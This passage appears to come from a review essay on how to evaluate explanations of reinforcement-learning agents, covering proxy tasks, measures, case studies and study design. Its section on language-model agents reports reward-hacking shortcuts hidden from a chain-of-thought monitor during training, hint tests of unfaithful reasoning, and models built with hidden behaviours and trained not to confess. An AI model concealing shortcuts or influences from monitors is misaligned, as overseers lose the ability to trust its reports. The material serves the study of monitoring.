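Researchers use predicting what a system will do as a proxy task, in place of the decision that the explanation is supposed to improve. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They studied AI advice about the nutritional content of meals, not learned agents. Some participants predicted the AI's answer from its explanation, while others used the AI's help to make the judgement themselves. Performance on the prediction task did not indicate how well people made the actual decisions, and neither did their trust or preferences.

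The finding about preferences agrees with what Towers and colleagues later found for a learned agent. There is less evidence on the other finding. Repeating it with a learned agent would require giving the same explanations to people who predict the agent and to people who decide whether to rely on it, and none of the game studies above did both.

An explanation can make people better at supervising an agent while making their predictions of its behaviour less accurate. A prediction task only requires volunteers to foresee the agent's choice, whether or not it is a mistake, but a supervisor has to notice the mistakes. Suppose the robot completes 98 runs out of 100 properly and drives down the stairs in the other two. A volunteer who always predicts success is right 98 per cent of the time but never prevents a fall. Now suppose an explanation helps a supervisor to foresee both falls but also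 causes ten false alarms. The supervisor's predictions are right only 90 per cent of the time, so the explanation would fail a study that measured only prediction. But if one fall does as much harm as 50 needless stops, the explanation reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 100 needless stops to 10.

#### What people already know

A result can also fail to carry over because the people are different. Someone who has played Pac-Man knows that ghosts kill and that energy pills make them harmless, so an explanation can leave this out. A newcomer given the same explanation may not know why the agent is suddenly chasing a ghost.

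Experienced operators, such as air traffic controllers, may already expect what a well-trained agent will do, which leaves less for an explanation to add. They may also spot a false explanation that a volunteer would accept, or wrongly assume that an agent follows ordinary professional practice when it has learned something else. Some of these effects could increase the benefit of explanations and others could reduce it, so nobody can tell from a study of volunteers whether operators would benefit more, less or not at all.

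Towers and colleagues tried to predict their participants' accuracy from age, gender, education, and knowledge of AI and Ms. Pac-Man. Together these factors accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation, and the researchers concluded that none was a useful predictor. But their participants were all online volunteers from North America and the UK with English as their first language, too narrow a group to show how a professional controller would do. Milani and colleagues recommend accounting for domain expertise in user studies.

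#### Time and consequences

Time pressure is hard to study with ordinary surveys because participants choose how long to take. In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, people who took longer in total were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.325, or about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. This doesn't show what a time limit would do, because slower participants may have been more careful, and a limit would change how everyone reads.

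Time pressure could also change how the methods rank. Someone can read a sentence about the next action in a couple of seconds, but a video takes its full running time to watch. If a supervisor has ten seconds to decide, a shorter, less informative explanation may be the only one that helps.

The stakes differ too. Towers and colleagues paid each person £5 for completing the survey, and nobody lost money or got hurt because of a wrong answer. A supervisor may have to justify the delay after stopping a robot needlessly, or an accident after failing to stop it. That responsibility could make people read the explanations more carefully, or follow the agent so that they can blame it afterwards. Testing on clinicians and operators is the obvious remedy, but it costs far more than an online survey.

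### Measures that survive long episodes and continuous actions

To apply results from games to roads or factories, researchers need measures that still work there. Gyevnar and Towers compare several objective measures, which are based on what people do rather than on their opinions. Some of these are hard to use in real tasks, which often have episodes lasting thousands of steps, or continuous actions, such as a steering angle, that can't be listed as a handful of options. The table includes their comparison and adds inferences from how each measure works.

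| Measure | Long episodes | Continuous actions | Other difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Weak, since each answer covers one step | Weak without a list of options or a margin of error | People may guess correctly without the explanation |
| Predicting the overall goal | Strong | Strong | Needs several agents trained on different rewards |
| Predicting the next sub-goal | Strong | Strong | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
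| Finding a change that alters the action | Weak, since each answer covers one decision | Needs a rule for what counts as a different action | Finding the smallest change can take a lot of computing |
| Score of a person and agent working together | Strong | Strong | The team may do well without any explanation |
| Conflicts between teammates | Strong | Strong | Hard to measure |
| Time taken | Works as a supplement | Works as a supplement | Very noisy |

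Next-action prediction is the easiest task to set up, because it needs only one agent and a set of situations. Researchers can extend it by asking people to predict several actions in a row or to identify the worst available action. Long sequences are hard to predict exactly, because small errors add up. If someone predicts each action correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting 20 in a row right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. For 100 actions it is below 1 per cent. A person may understand where a robot is going and still fail this test, because the robot could get there by many slightly different paths.

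For continuous actions, Gyevnar and Towers suggest giving participants a selection of possible actions to choose from. The difficulty then depends on the options, since choosing between hard left and hard right is much easier than choosing between 4 and 6 degrees. The alternative is to accept any answer within a set margin of the correct one. If a car can steer up to 30 degrees either way and the researcher accepts errors of up to 5 degrees, a random guess will be right roughly one time in six. On a straight road, a participant who always answers "straight ahead" will be right almost every time. Participants' scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what simple strategies like these achieve.

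Goal prediction avoids both problems, since participants never have to name an action and the goal covers the whole episode. But the score depends on which wrong answers the researcher offers, as the Ms. Pac-Man results show. The reward summary looked useful there because one of the four goals had a negative reward. If all four had been positive, participants who saw the summary might have done little better than chance.

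Gyevnar and Towers suggest that researchers label an agent's sub-goals by hand, because there is no objective way to identify them. The participants' score would then measure agreement with the person who wrote the labels, who might be wrong about the agent.

Most of these tests also exclude explanations that contain the answer. Predicting the agent's next action is trivial if the explanation names it, and so is predicting its goal if the explanation describes it. A counterfactual explanation shows a change that would alter the agent's action, so it contains the answer when participants are asked to find such a change. Researchers therefore can't compare every type of explanation fairly on any one of these tests, and a method's rank may depend on which types the test excludes.

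Team performance has no such restriction, and it comes closest to what an employer cares about. Gyevnar and Towers cite work by Puri and colleagues, who measured how well people solved chess puzzles when a supporting agent gave them explanations. A good score doesn't by itself show that the explanations helped, because a strong agent can make up for a weak partner. As with the planned repair benchmark, researchers have to subtract the score people get with the same agent but no explanations.

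## Tests on robots, patient records, commercial services and language-model agents

A test outside a simple simulation can involve real data, a real machine, real users or real decisions, but a test with one of these may lack the others. For example, an agent trained on hospital records learns from real patients' data but does not treat any patients. An engineer repairing a commercial game fixes a real fault as part of their job, but the game's agents act only in a simulated world.

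### A fault in a commercial game

NetEase, a Chinese games company, uses reinforcement learning to train bots that play in its online games. When a bot behaves oddly, engineers guess at a cause, run an experiment and adjust the training. They often repeat this many times, and each round is slow because the bot has to learn again. *XRL-Bench* describes how the engineers used TabularSHAP, which explains an agent through decision trees fitted to its behaviour, to find a fault in the fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint.

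Expert players follow a left attack directly with a skill called ShengLong, but the bots tended to attack twice first. The engineers investigated in two stages:

1. They ran many fights and calculated which inputs most affected the use of ShengLong. The top five were whether the skill was available, the bot's position in a sequence of moves, its high health, whether another skill was available, and whether the opponent was on the ground. This matched their expectations, so they concluded that the bot was working normally overall.
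2. They then went through one faulty fight step by step. At step 11 the bot attacked again, and the main factor against ShengLong was that the game listed the skill as unavailable.

The cause was a bug in the programming interface. After an attack, the game did not register that the bot was still on the ground, so it wrongly marked the skill as unavailable. Once the engineers fixed this, the bots learned the expert sequence.

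The game, the engineers, the fault and the repair were all real. The repair also tested the explanation, because correcting the availability signal changed the bots' behaviour as the explanation implied it would. But this is one case, chosen by the method's developers, who did not measure how long the engineers would have needed without TabularSHAP. An engineer who printed the list of available skills at step 11 might have found the same clue.

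The first stage also shows the danger of judging an explanation by whether it looks sensible. The availability of ShengLong was at the top of the list, and the engineers took this as a sign that nothing was wrong, but the game was sending the bot wrong values for that input. The list may have been faithful, but knowing which inputs an agent relies on doesn't reveal whether those inputs are correct. The engineers found the error only by looking at a single moment.

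### Bike sharing in New York

Bike-sharing companies have to move bikes from full stations to empty ones before riders need them. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, explained an agent that does this in CitiBikes, a simulation based on New York City's system. The agent sees more than 30 measurements, including the bikes and empty docks at each station, the weather and the temperature. At each step it can move up to ten bikes between any two of five stations, which gives 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 possible actions. The reward is:

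reward = −(bike shortage / trips required) − 0.001 × bikes moved

The task comes from a real service, but the bikes and riders are simulated, and nobody who runs such a service took part. The case study tests whether the methods work on a larger problem, but doesn't measure whether they help anyone.

Gajcin developed RACCER, a method for finding counterfactual explanations, such as that the agent would have sent more bikes to the park if the temperature had been higher. RACCER searches through situations that the simulation can reach. One version, RACCER-Rewind, looks for changes in the agent's past, and another, RACCER-Advance, looks for changes in its future. The comparison method, GANterfactual-RL, trains a network to generate changed situations directly, so it can produce impossible ones.

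Gajcin first tested both methods in four smaller environments: two simple grids (a frozen lake and a grid world), a motorway simulator, and a farm where the agent grows crops. None had more than 7 actions. The table shows the results for RACCER-Rewind and the share of GANterfactual-RL's explanations that obeyed the rules of each environment.

| Environment | Cases explained by RACCER-Rewind | Explanations per case | Seconds per case | Realistic explanations from GANterfactual-RL |
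|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 71% | 8.3 | 3 | 100% |
| Grid world | 74% | 3.1 | 7 | 32% |
| Motorway | 100% | 2.3 | 452 | 100% |
| Farm | 35% | 1.7 | 84 | 50% |
| Bike sharing | 100% | 1.0 | 126 | 39% |

RACCER-Rewind's explanations were much worse on bike sharing than in the smaller environments, although it explained every case and all its explanations obeyed the rules. Gajcin limited the search to situations within five actions of the original, and every counterfactual RACCER-Rewind found was at that limit, compared with two or three actions away in the smaller environments. Gajcin also measured how reliably a path of actions leads to the counterfactual outcome when chance events vary. RACCER-Rewind scored between 0.25 and 0.62 on this measure in the smaller environments and 0.00 on bike sharing. An operator who read one of its bike-sharing explanations would learn about a distant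 situation that depends on particular chance events.

Gajcin suspects that the number of actions is responsible. With 250 actions, the agent would choose any particular alternative in only a small share of situations, which leaves fewer good ones to find. This is plausible, but Gajcin doesn't test it separately from the larger number of inputs or the unpredictable demand. If it is right, a simulation with 20 stations would be much harder still, because it would have 20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000 actions. The perfect coverage was also easier to achieve because Gajcin used only the agent's four most frequent actions as alternatives.

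GANterfactual-RL's explanations were all realistic on the motorway, but two-thirds of those for the much simpler grid world broke the rules of that environment. The method's error rate probably depends on how strictly an environment's rules limit which inputs can occur together, rather than on the environment's size. In the bike-sharing test, an explanation counted as realistic if it satisfied three rules, such as that a station can't hold more bikes than it has docks. An explanation could satisfy all three and still describe a pattern of demand that never occurs in New York.

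The evidence that people benefit comes from a grid world and from RACCER-HTS, a slower version of the method. In a study with more than 150 participants, those who saw its explanations predicted the agent's actions 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for GANterfactual-RL, a statistically significant difference. They were no better at telling apart two agents with different preferences. RACCER-HTS searches a tree of possible actions and took about an hour per explanation in the motorway and farm environments, so Gajcin left it out of the realistic bike-sharing test. Nobody tested the faster versions' counterfactuals on people.

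Gajcin also tested semifactual explanations, which describe a change in the situation that would not alter the agent's action. For example, the agent might still send bikes to the park even if demand in the city centre were higher. The thesis's two methods explained 64 and 93 per cent of the bike-sharing cases. In a grid-world study with more than 90 participants, people given explanations from these methods predicted the agent correctly 75.0 and 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.6 per cent for a method borrowed from other kinds of machine learning. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of that size.

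The word "real" is also ambiguous in studies of traffic lights, heating and power grids. Tests in a simulator with real demand data can show that an explanation method is too slow or that its output breaks the rules, but not whether a dispatcher would understand the output or whether the agent would behave the same way with faulty sensors.

### From a driving simulator to a car

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, explained agents in several Atari games and in Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent receives camera images. Their method trains a second network to make an attention mask, which gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1:

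1. Train the agent, then freeze it.
2. Run the agent and record the images it receives.
3. For each image, let the second network produce a mask, and multiply the image by it so that pixels with low weights turn dark.
4. Feed the masked image to the agent and compare its action with the original one.
5. Adjust the second network so that the action stays the same while the mask keeps as little of the image as possible.

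If π is the agent's policy, *s* the image and *f*(*s*) the mask, the two aims are:

π(*f*(*s*) ⊙ *s*) ≈ π(*s*), with ‖*f*(*s*)‖₁ as small as possible

The second expression adds up the weights. If the car steers 5 degrees left when given the whole image and 5.1 degrees left when given only the centre line, the mask would mark the centre line as most of the evidence for that decision. This approach suits driving because steering angles are continuous and the method only needs to compare two of them. It also produces sharper outlines than blurring patches of the image.

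The smallest mask can leave out features that the car uses. If the car can steer equally well by the centre line or the kerb, the mask only needs to keep one of them, and a reader will wrongly conclude that the car ignores the other. Darkening is also a weak test of anything already dark. Multiplying a black road surface by zero hardly changes it, so the mask can leave out the road even if the car depends on it.

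Shi and colleagues report that the masks help explain why agents perform well or badly, especially in unfamiliar scenes. They use two scores, which compare the area the mask marks with the "true" task-relevant area and the "true" background. If the masks are faithful, these scores help find agents that attend to the wrong things. But the scores would be misleading as a test of the masks themselves. If the researcher had listed the stairs as the relevant object, a faithful mask for the robot that relies on yellow tape would mark the tape and get a poor score.

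Duckietown also exists as a physical model town with small robot cars, so researchers could repeat part of this test on a real robot. While the car drove normally, a computer would feed the full and masked camera images to a copy of its network and compare the steering angles. This wouldn't require resetting the world or letting the car act on a masked image. If the two angles matched in the simulator but not in the model town, the explanation would not have carried over to the robot.

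A mismatch would still have two possible causes. The driving network may use different cues on real images, or the mask network may fail on them because it was trained on simulated ones. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to change the road itself, for example by covering the centre line, and watch what the car does. This would take much longer, and they would have to repeat the runs because light and starting position vary by chance.

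A small car on an empty model road would test an explanation method on real camera images, but not on the traffic and pedestrians that make driving difficult.

### Patient records

Hospitals don't let an untested agent choose drugs, so researchers train treatment agents on records of what doctors did. These studies, including the one by Davoodi and Komeili, use real patients, doctors' decisions and outcomes, but the agent's decisions aren't carried out.

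This makes it difficult even to estimate how good the agent is. The usual approach, off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent would have done. If doctors gave a drug to 20 per cent of similar patients and the agent would always give it, each patient who received it counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times. The weights multiply over a course of treatment. If the doctors and the agent agree on half of all decisions, independently each time, they agree on ten in a row with probability:

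0.5¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024

Out of 10,000 patients, only about ten would have received the agent's treatment throughout. If eight survived, the estimated survival rate would be 80 per cent, and one wrongly recorded death would change it by 10 percentage points.

Gottesman and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, designed a method for explaining estimates of how well a policy performs. It finds the observations whose removal would change the estimate most and selects some for experts to check. They tried it on medical simulations and on real intensive-care data. Doctors can use knowledge that online volunteers lack to notice, for example, that an influential blood pressure reading is impossible. But the method explains only the estimate, so a doctor who trusts it may still not know why the agent recommends a particular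 drug.

Explanations of the recommendations themselves are harder to evaluate with patient records. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the researchers knew each agent's goal and could mark every answer right or wrong. When a doctor reads an explanation and rejects the drug the agent recommended, the record doesn't show whether that was the right decision, because it contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. Researchers could instead plant a known fault in an agent, such as by training it on records with two drugs swapped, and test whether explanations help doctors find it. They could then check the doctors' answers, though doctors who find planted faults might still miss natural ones.

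### Agents that explain themselves in writing

Language models now act as agents in real software, where they write code, search files and use other programs, often with real consequences. Many write out their reasoning before they act, and people read this chain of thought as an explanation, so nobody has to build a separate explanation method.

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates how often researchers treat chain of thought as an explanation of a model. Of 1,000 papers from one year that used chain of thought in a model or dataset, 244 treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. The share was 16 out of 42 for medical AI and 17 out of 27 for autonomous systems. With only 27 papers, the true share for autonomous systems could be anywhere from about 44 to 78 per cent, but even the lower figure is well above the overall 24 per cent. The paper challenges this use of chain of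 thought because written reasoning is part of the model's output and need not match the calculation that led to its answer.

#### Planted hints and harder problems

A common test of written reasoning works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to B.
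4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, and count it as unfaithful if it doesn't.

The test is strong because the researcher adds the hint and so knows that it made a difference. A few models may switch answers by chance, so a careful researcher also counts how often they switch to answers the hint did not suggest. The test gives no useful score for a model that ignores the hints.

The questions are also very narrow. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study of three models trained to reason at length, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. These models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training, but the study used only hints that invite the model to agree with someone and questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Relying on one collection resembles testing an explanation method in one game. Although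 the models are real products, answering an exam question doesn't involve taking a series of actions in an environment, and the answers have no consequences.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's calculation is spread across a large network, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, many explanations that failed the hint test passed another measure of faithfulness, and in some models more than half did. Giving the models a larger token budget also made them mention the hint much more often.

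The other common approach is to edit the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes tests of this kind on Claude models, in which a researcher can cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it. If a mistake in the third step leads to a wrong answer, the model was using that step. If the answer never changes, the model may not be using the reasoning at all.

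These two approaches can disagree about the same text without either being wrong. Suppose a purchasing agent is choosing between two suppliers, and a note in its files mentions that the manager likes supplier B. The agent's reasoning compares prices and delivery dates, gives more weight to delivery than it would have without the note, and picks B. Deleting the comparison changes the choice, so the decision does depend on the reasoning, but the reasoning never mentions the note. It is a faithful account for an engineer who wants to know how the agent weighed the offers, but not for an auditor looking for favouritism.

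The simple hint test therefore understates faithfulness, if that means whether the written steps contribute to the answer, but it doesn't understate the risk that they leave out an important influence, which is what matters to someone monitoring the agent. *Lie to Me* describes research that similarly distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. It found that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit key factors, and that this varied sharply between model families.

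The benefit of a larger budget also depends on what a monitor reads. If the benefit comes from longer reasoning, anyone who reads that reasoning gains, but a monitor may not gain from extra attempts. For example, a model that mentions a hint in 20 per cent of its attempts has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of mentioning it at least once in ten independent attempts. A supervisor who reads only the attempt that the agent acts on still has just a 20 per cent chance of seeing the mention.

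The result is likely to change with harder problems. A model can follow the hint "the answer is B" without writing anything down. If the hint is a long formula that has to be solved first, most models will need to write out intermediate steps, and a reader can see them using the formula. Written reasoning on harder problems could therefore reveal more of the work a model can't do silently. It would not reveal more about simple influences such as the manager's preference, which take no work to follow however hard the rest of the task is.

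*Lie to Me* also reports earlier findings that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Another study in its review found that a model's internal drafts may be more faithful than the output it shows. A test on complete drafts may then overstate what users can learn if they see only the final answer or a summary.

#### When training changes the explanation

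Further training can change an agent's written reasoning as well as its behavior, because the agent itself produces that reasoning. A decision tree fitted after training does not have this weakness.

Google reported in October 2026 that, during a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also been applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but the model could also avoid it by leaving them out of its reasoning.

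Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
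| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. Suppose the 26 per cent rise was in the number of shortcuts the model took, from 100 to 126. The shortcuts it didn't mention would increase from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would fall from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the model's own account would see a drop of about 10 per cent.

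Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Both runs involved one company's models, so the penalty might have a larger or smaller effect on other companies' models. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

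Early in the training run, the model mentioned 89 per cent of its shortcuts. By the end of the same run, it mentioned 64 per cent. An earlier faithfulness test is therefore weak evidence about a model that has since had more training, even if its name and its tasks are the same.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when asked. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be very good at this, but nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. The absence of a suspicious sentence is therefore weaker evidence for some models than for others, though the ability itself doesn't show that a model hides anything.

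Changes in a model's design could matter as much as changes in its training. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. In general, such a model can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. If it can work out an intermediate step this way, it doesn't have to write that step down, so it may be able to solve hard problems without showing its reasoning.

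## What evidence would support a wider claim

Researchers can support a wider claim about an explanation method by testing more of what the claim covers. For example, they would need to test the method on more agents before making claims about other agents, and with supervisors before making claims about supervisors. The table lists the evidence needed for five claims.

| Claim | What to sample | What to vary | What to measure |
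|---|---|---|---|
| Works for this agent in this game | Many situations from the agent's play, including rare ones | The objects and cues that the explanations mention | Faithfulness: whether the agent reacts as the explanations imply. Usefulness: what people can do with and without them |
| Works for agents trained this way in this game | Ten or more agents | The random start of training, and nothing else | Both, and how much they differ between agents |
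| Works for games of this kind | Ten or more games, listed before testing | Length, chance, hidden information, type of input, number of actions | Both, and how much they differ between games |
| Works for this robot in this warehouse | The warehouse's own routes, shifts, supervisors and faults | Lighting, traffic, floor markings, time to decide | Faithfulness on the real floor; accidents prevented and needless stops |
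| Works for learned agents generally | Every family of environment, several training algorithms, several groups of users | All of the above | The share of settings in which the method fails |

The warehouse claim doesn't depend on the claims about games. A company could support it by testing the method only in its own warehouse, and good results from fifty games wouldn't replace those tests. No number of successful tests can prove the claim about learned agents in general, but they can put an upper limit on how often the method might fail.

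### Choosing environments that differ

Ten popular Atari games have much in common, so a method that works in all ten may depend on something they share. A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing environments for their properties:

1. List the properties that might affect the method, with a reason for each.
2. Put the available environments in a table with one column per property.
3. Pick a set in which every property varies and no two always vary together.
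4. Fix the list before testing the method on any of them.

*Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) offers a starting list of properties that vary between environments: how far ahead the agent has to plan, how often it receives a reward, the form of its inputs, the number of actions, and the amount of chance. For example, Frostbite requires long plans, and Montezuma's Revenge rarely gives a reward. For explanation methods, the list should also include hidden information and the presence of other agents.

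If every game in the set with pixel input also has long episodes, a researcher whose method fails in those games can't tell whether the pixel input or the episode length caused the failure.

### Changing one property at a time

An adjustable environment lets a researcher change a single property and leave the rest alone. In Toybox, the set of rebuilt Atari games described earlier, a researcher can pause play, edit the state of the game and resume from there. A test of an explanation then has five steps:

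1. Write down what the explanation implies the agent will do after a particular change.
2. Make the change.
3. Confirm that the change took effect and altered nothing else.
4. Run the agent many times with and without the change.
5. Compare the results with the prediction.

Tosch and colleagues tested the claim that Breakout agents aim at tunnels this way. For each brick in turn, they removed every other brick in its column, which left a tunnel one brick short of complete. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have cleared the last brick quickly wherever it was. Instead, the agent cleared one central column very quickly and a few bricks to the left somewhat more slowly, and took about equally long over the rest. It hit the ball to predictable places whatever the layout. This agent had learned with the PPO algorithm, and Atrey and colleagues had tested an A2C agent, so the evidence against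 the claim now comes from agents trained with two different algorithms.

The third step matters because a game can undo a researcher's change. In the original Amidar, the enemies appear to follow a fixed list of positions. If a researcher moves an enemy, it jumps back to the next position on the list, and an agent that didn't react would seem to be ignoring enemies. Tosch and colleagues therefore built versions in which the enemies move at random or chase the player.

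*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters the original Atari games by overwriting the console's memory as the game runs. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height from the paddle. The researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, which should make the game no harder. The average score of agents trained on the normal game fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so it was not too hard to learn. Saliency maps of the original agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests to a viewer that the agent follows the ball.

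In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) concentrated on simplifying games, because a lower score on a harder game might show only that the agent can't cope with the difficulty. They expanded HackAtari to more than 224 variations of 33 games and recruited 128 people to check that human players could handle a selection of them. Each person practised one game, then played that game and one variation of it for 15 minutes each. For every algorithm tested, the trained agents did worse overall on the variations.

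A researcher who changes an environment can keep the agent or train a new one. Keeping the agent tests whether an explanation correctly predicts its behaviour. Training a new one tests whether the method can explain agents from environments with the new property, but the new agent sometimes learns nothing. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemies from Kangaroo and the barrels from Donkey Kong, people scored much higher. Agents trained on these easier versions scored zero, so an explanation method tested there would have had only failed agents to explain.

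### Predicting the result before running the test

Researchers can test a method more strictly by setting some environments aside while developing it, then publishing a prediction of whether it will help in each before running it there. Publishing first matters because a researcher can nearly always find a reason for a result after seeing it. Predicting that the method will help in one environment and fail in another is more informative than predicting success in both, because it also tests the researcher's account of why the method works.

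For *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber, Demmler and colleagues registered their hypotheses before comparing two ways of generating counterfactual images for Pac-Man agents. They expected their own method to help people understand the agents' strategies, and the older method, by Olson and colleagues, to do worse than no explanation because its images were often wrong about the agent. On average, people scored 1.65 out of 3 with the new method, 1.18 with the older method and 0.8 with no explanation, so the first prediction held but the second failed. Because the second prediction was registered in advance, readers can learn from its failure.

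In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) similarly kept development partly separate from testing. They built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, to test tools for finding them. They adjusted the tools on only 12 models, which covered 6 of the 14 behaviours. Their overall results include all 14, so the results for the other eight are a stricter test.

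### Planting a fault or a goal

By training an agent with a known fault or an unusual goal, researchers can create a right answer against which to judge explanations.

Rachum and colleagues plan to include a short-sighted agent in their repair benchmark. It moves on a 6 × 6 grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. The discount factor for each step of delay is normally 0.99, but the faulty agent's is 0.3. Suppose a small treasure is one step away and a large one is four steps away:

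| Discount factor | Small treasure | Large treasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.99⁴ × 10 ≈ 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.08 |

The faulty agent takes the small treasure. A good explanation should help someone discover that the agent undervalues distant rewards.

A researcher has to check that the fault changed the agent's behaviour. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. One agent was normal, one noticed cars from too far away, and one lost 10,000 points for drowning instead of 200. Over 2,000 test games, the last agent never drowned, but cars hit it 3,604 times because it wouldn't leave the road for the river. The fault clearly changed its behaviour, but they had also lowered this agent's initial expectations, which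 made it explore less, so the drowning penalty is only part of the correct explanation. Similarly, one of the three agents in the Pac-Man study used a different learning algorithm from the other two and trained for twice as long.

Planted faults also help to separate usefulness from faithfulness. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson et al., 2021), the Space Invaders study mentioned earlier, counterfactual images helped people pick out the agent that couldn't see its own ship. None of the 30 participants could name the fault after watching plain videos, but 60 per cent could after studying the images. Another 30 people instead saw real frames from similar moments in which the agent had acted differently. The number of them who picked out the faulty agent fell from 19 to 14, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the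 first group's improvement.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues later tested Olson's method on the same two agents. Only 17 to 18 per cent of its images made the agent take the action they were meant to produce. The images still revealed the fault, because the method never moved the ship that the faulty agent couldn't see. The method was less successful in Pac-Man, where neither counterfactual method helped people choose the better agent for a given purpose.

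How a researcher plants a fault in a model can affect how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models a behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. A language model then investigated each one. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool. With that tool, it succeeded in over 80 per cent of attempts on models taught through documents, but the tool's benefit largely disappeared on models taught through conversations and given the more effective training against confessing. A study that planted every fault through documents would therefore have made the tool look much more effective than it was.

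### What to compare an explanation with

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanation. A second group should watch a plain video of the agent for as long as the others spend on their explanations. If the video helps as much as a saliency map, people are benefiting from watching the agent, and the map adds nothing.

Some explanation methods fail even the easier comparison, which is against giving no explanation. Rachum and colleagues cite a study by Mills and colleagues (2023) in which a language model had to predict another model's behaviour, and none of the explanation methods helped it predict better than it did without an explanation.

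Their own benchmark will also include a group that receives a description of the fault, which gives a rough upper limit on how much an explanation could help. Suppose the average repair score is 0.5 without help, 0.6 with a decision tree and 0.9 with the description. The tree then provides a quarter of the possible improvement, because (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the description also raised the score only to 0.6, the fault would be easy to understand but hard to repair, and no explanation could have helped much.

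### Treating environments as a sample

Most studies analyse their participants as a sample from a larger population but treat the games as if no others existed. Psychologists call the same mistake with words or pictures the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The remedy is a statistical model with a separate term for each source of variation:

gain = average gain + effect of the environment + effect of the person + remainder

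The researcher estimates how much the environment effects vary and uses that estimate to calculate the likely gain in a new environment. Analysing the people and the environments separately is simpler, but *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, warns that this pushes the false positive rate above the stated rate.

A study with few environments may also miss a real gain. Suppose a method improves people's scores by 10 points on average, and the gain varies between games with a standard deviation of 12 points. Even with unlimited participants, a study with four games would have at most about a 22 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant gain. With 16 games, the chance could reach 88 per cent.

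The same applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers should replace the stimuli as well as the people, and often use more stimuli. Repeating a Pac-Man study with new volunteers is therefore a good check of the Pac-Man result but not of a claim about games in general. For reaction-time experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 stimuli. That figure can't be applied directly to studies of explanations, but for comparison, Towers and colleagues had 400 answers per method, all from one game.

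### A complete study for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants to claim that decision trees help supervisors decide when to stop a delivery robot in warehouses like its own.

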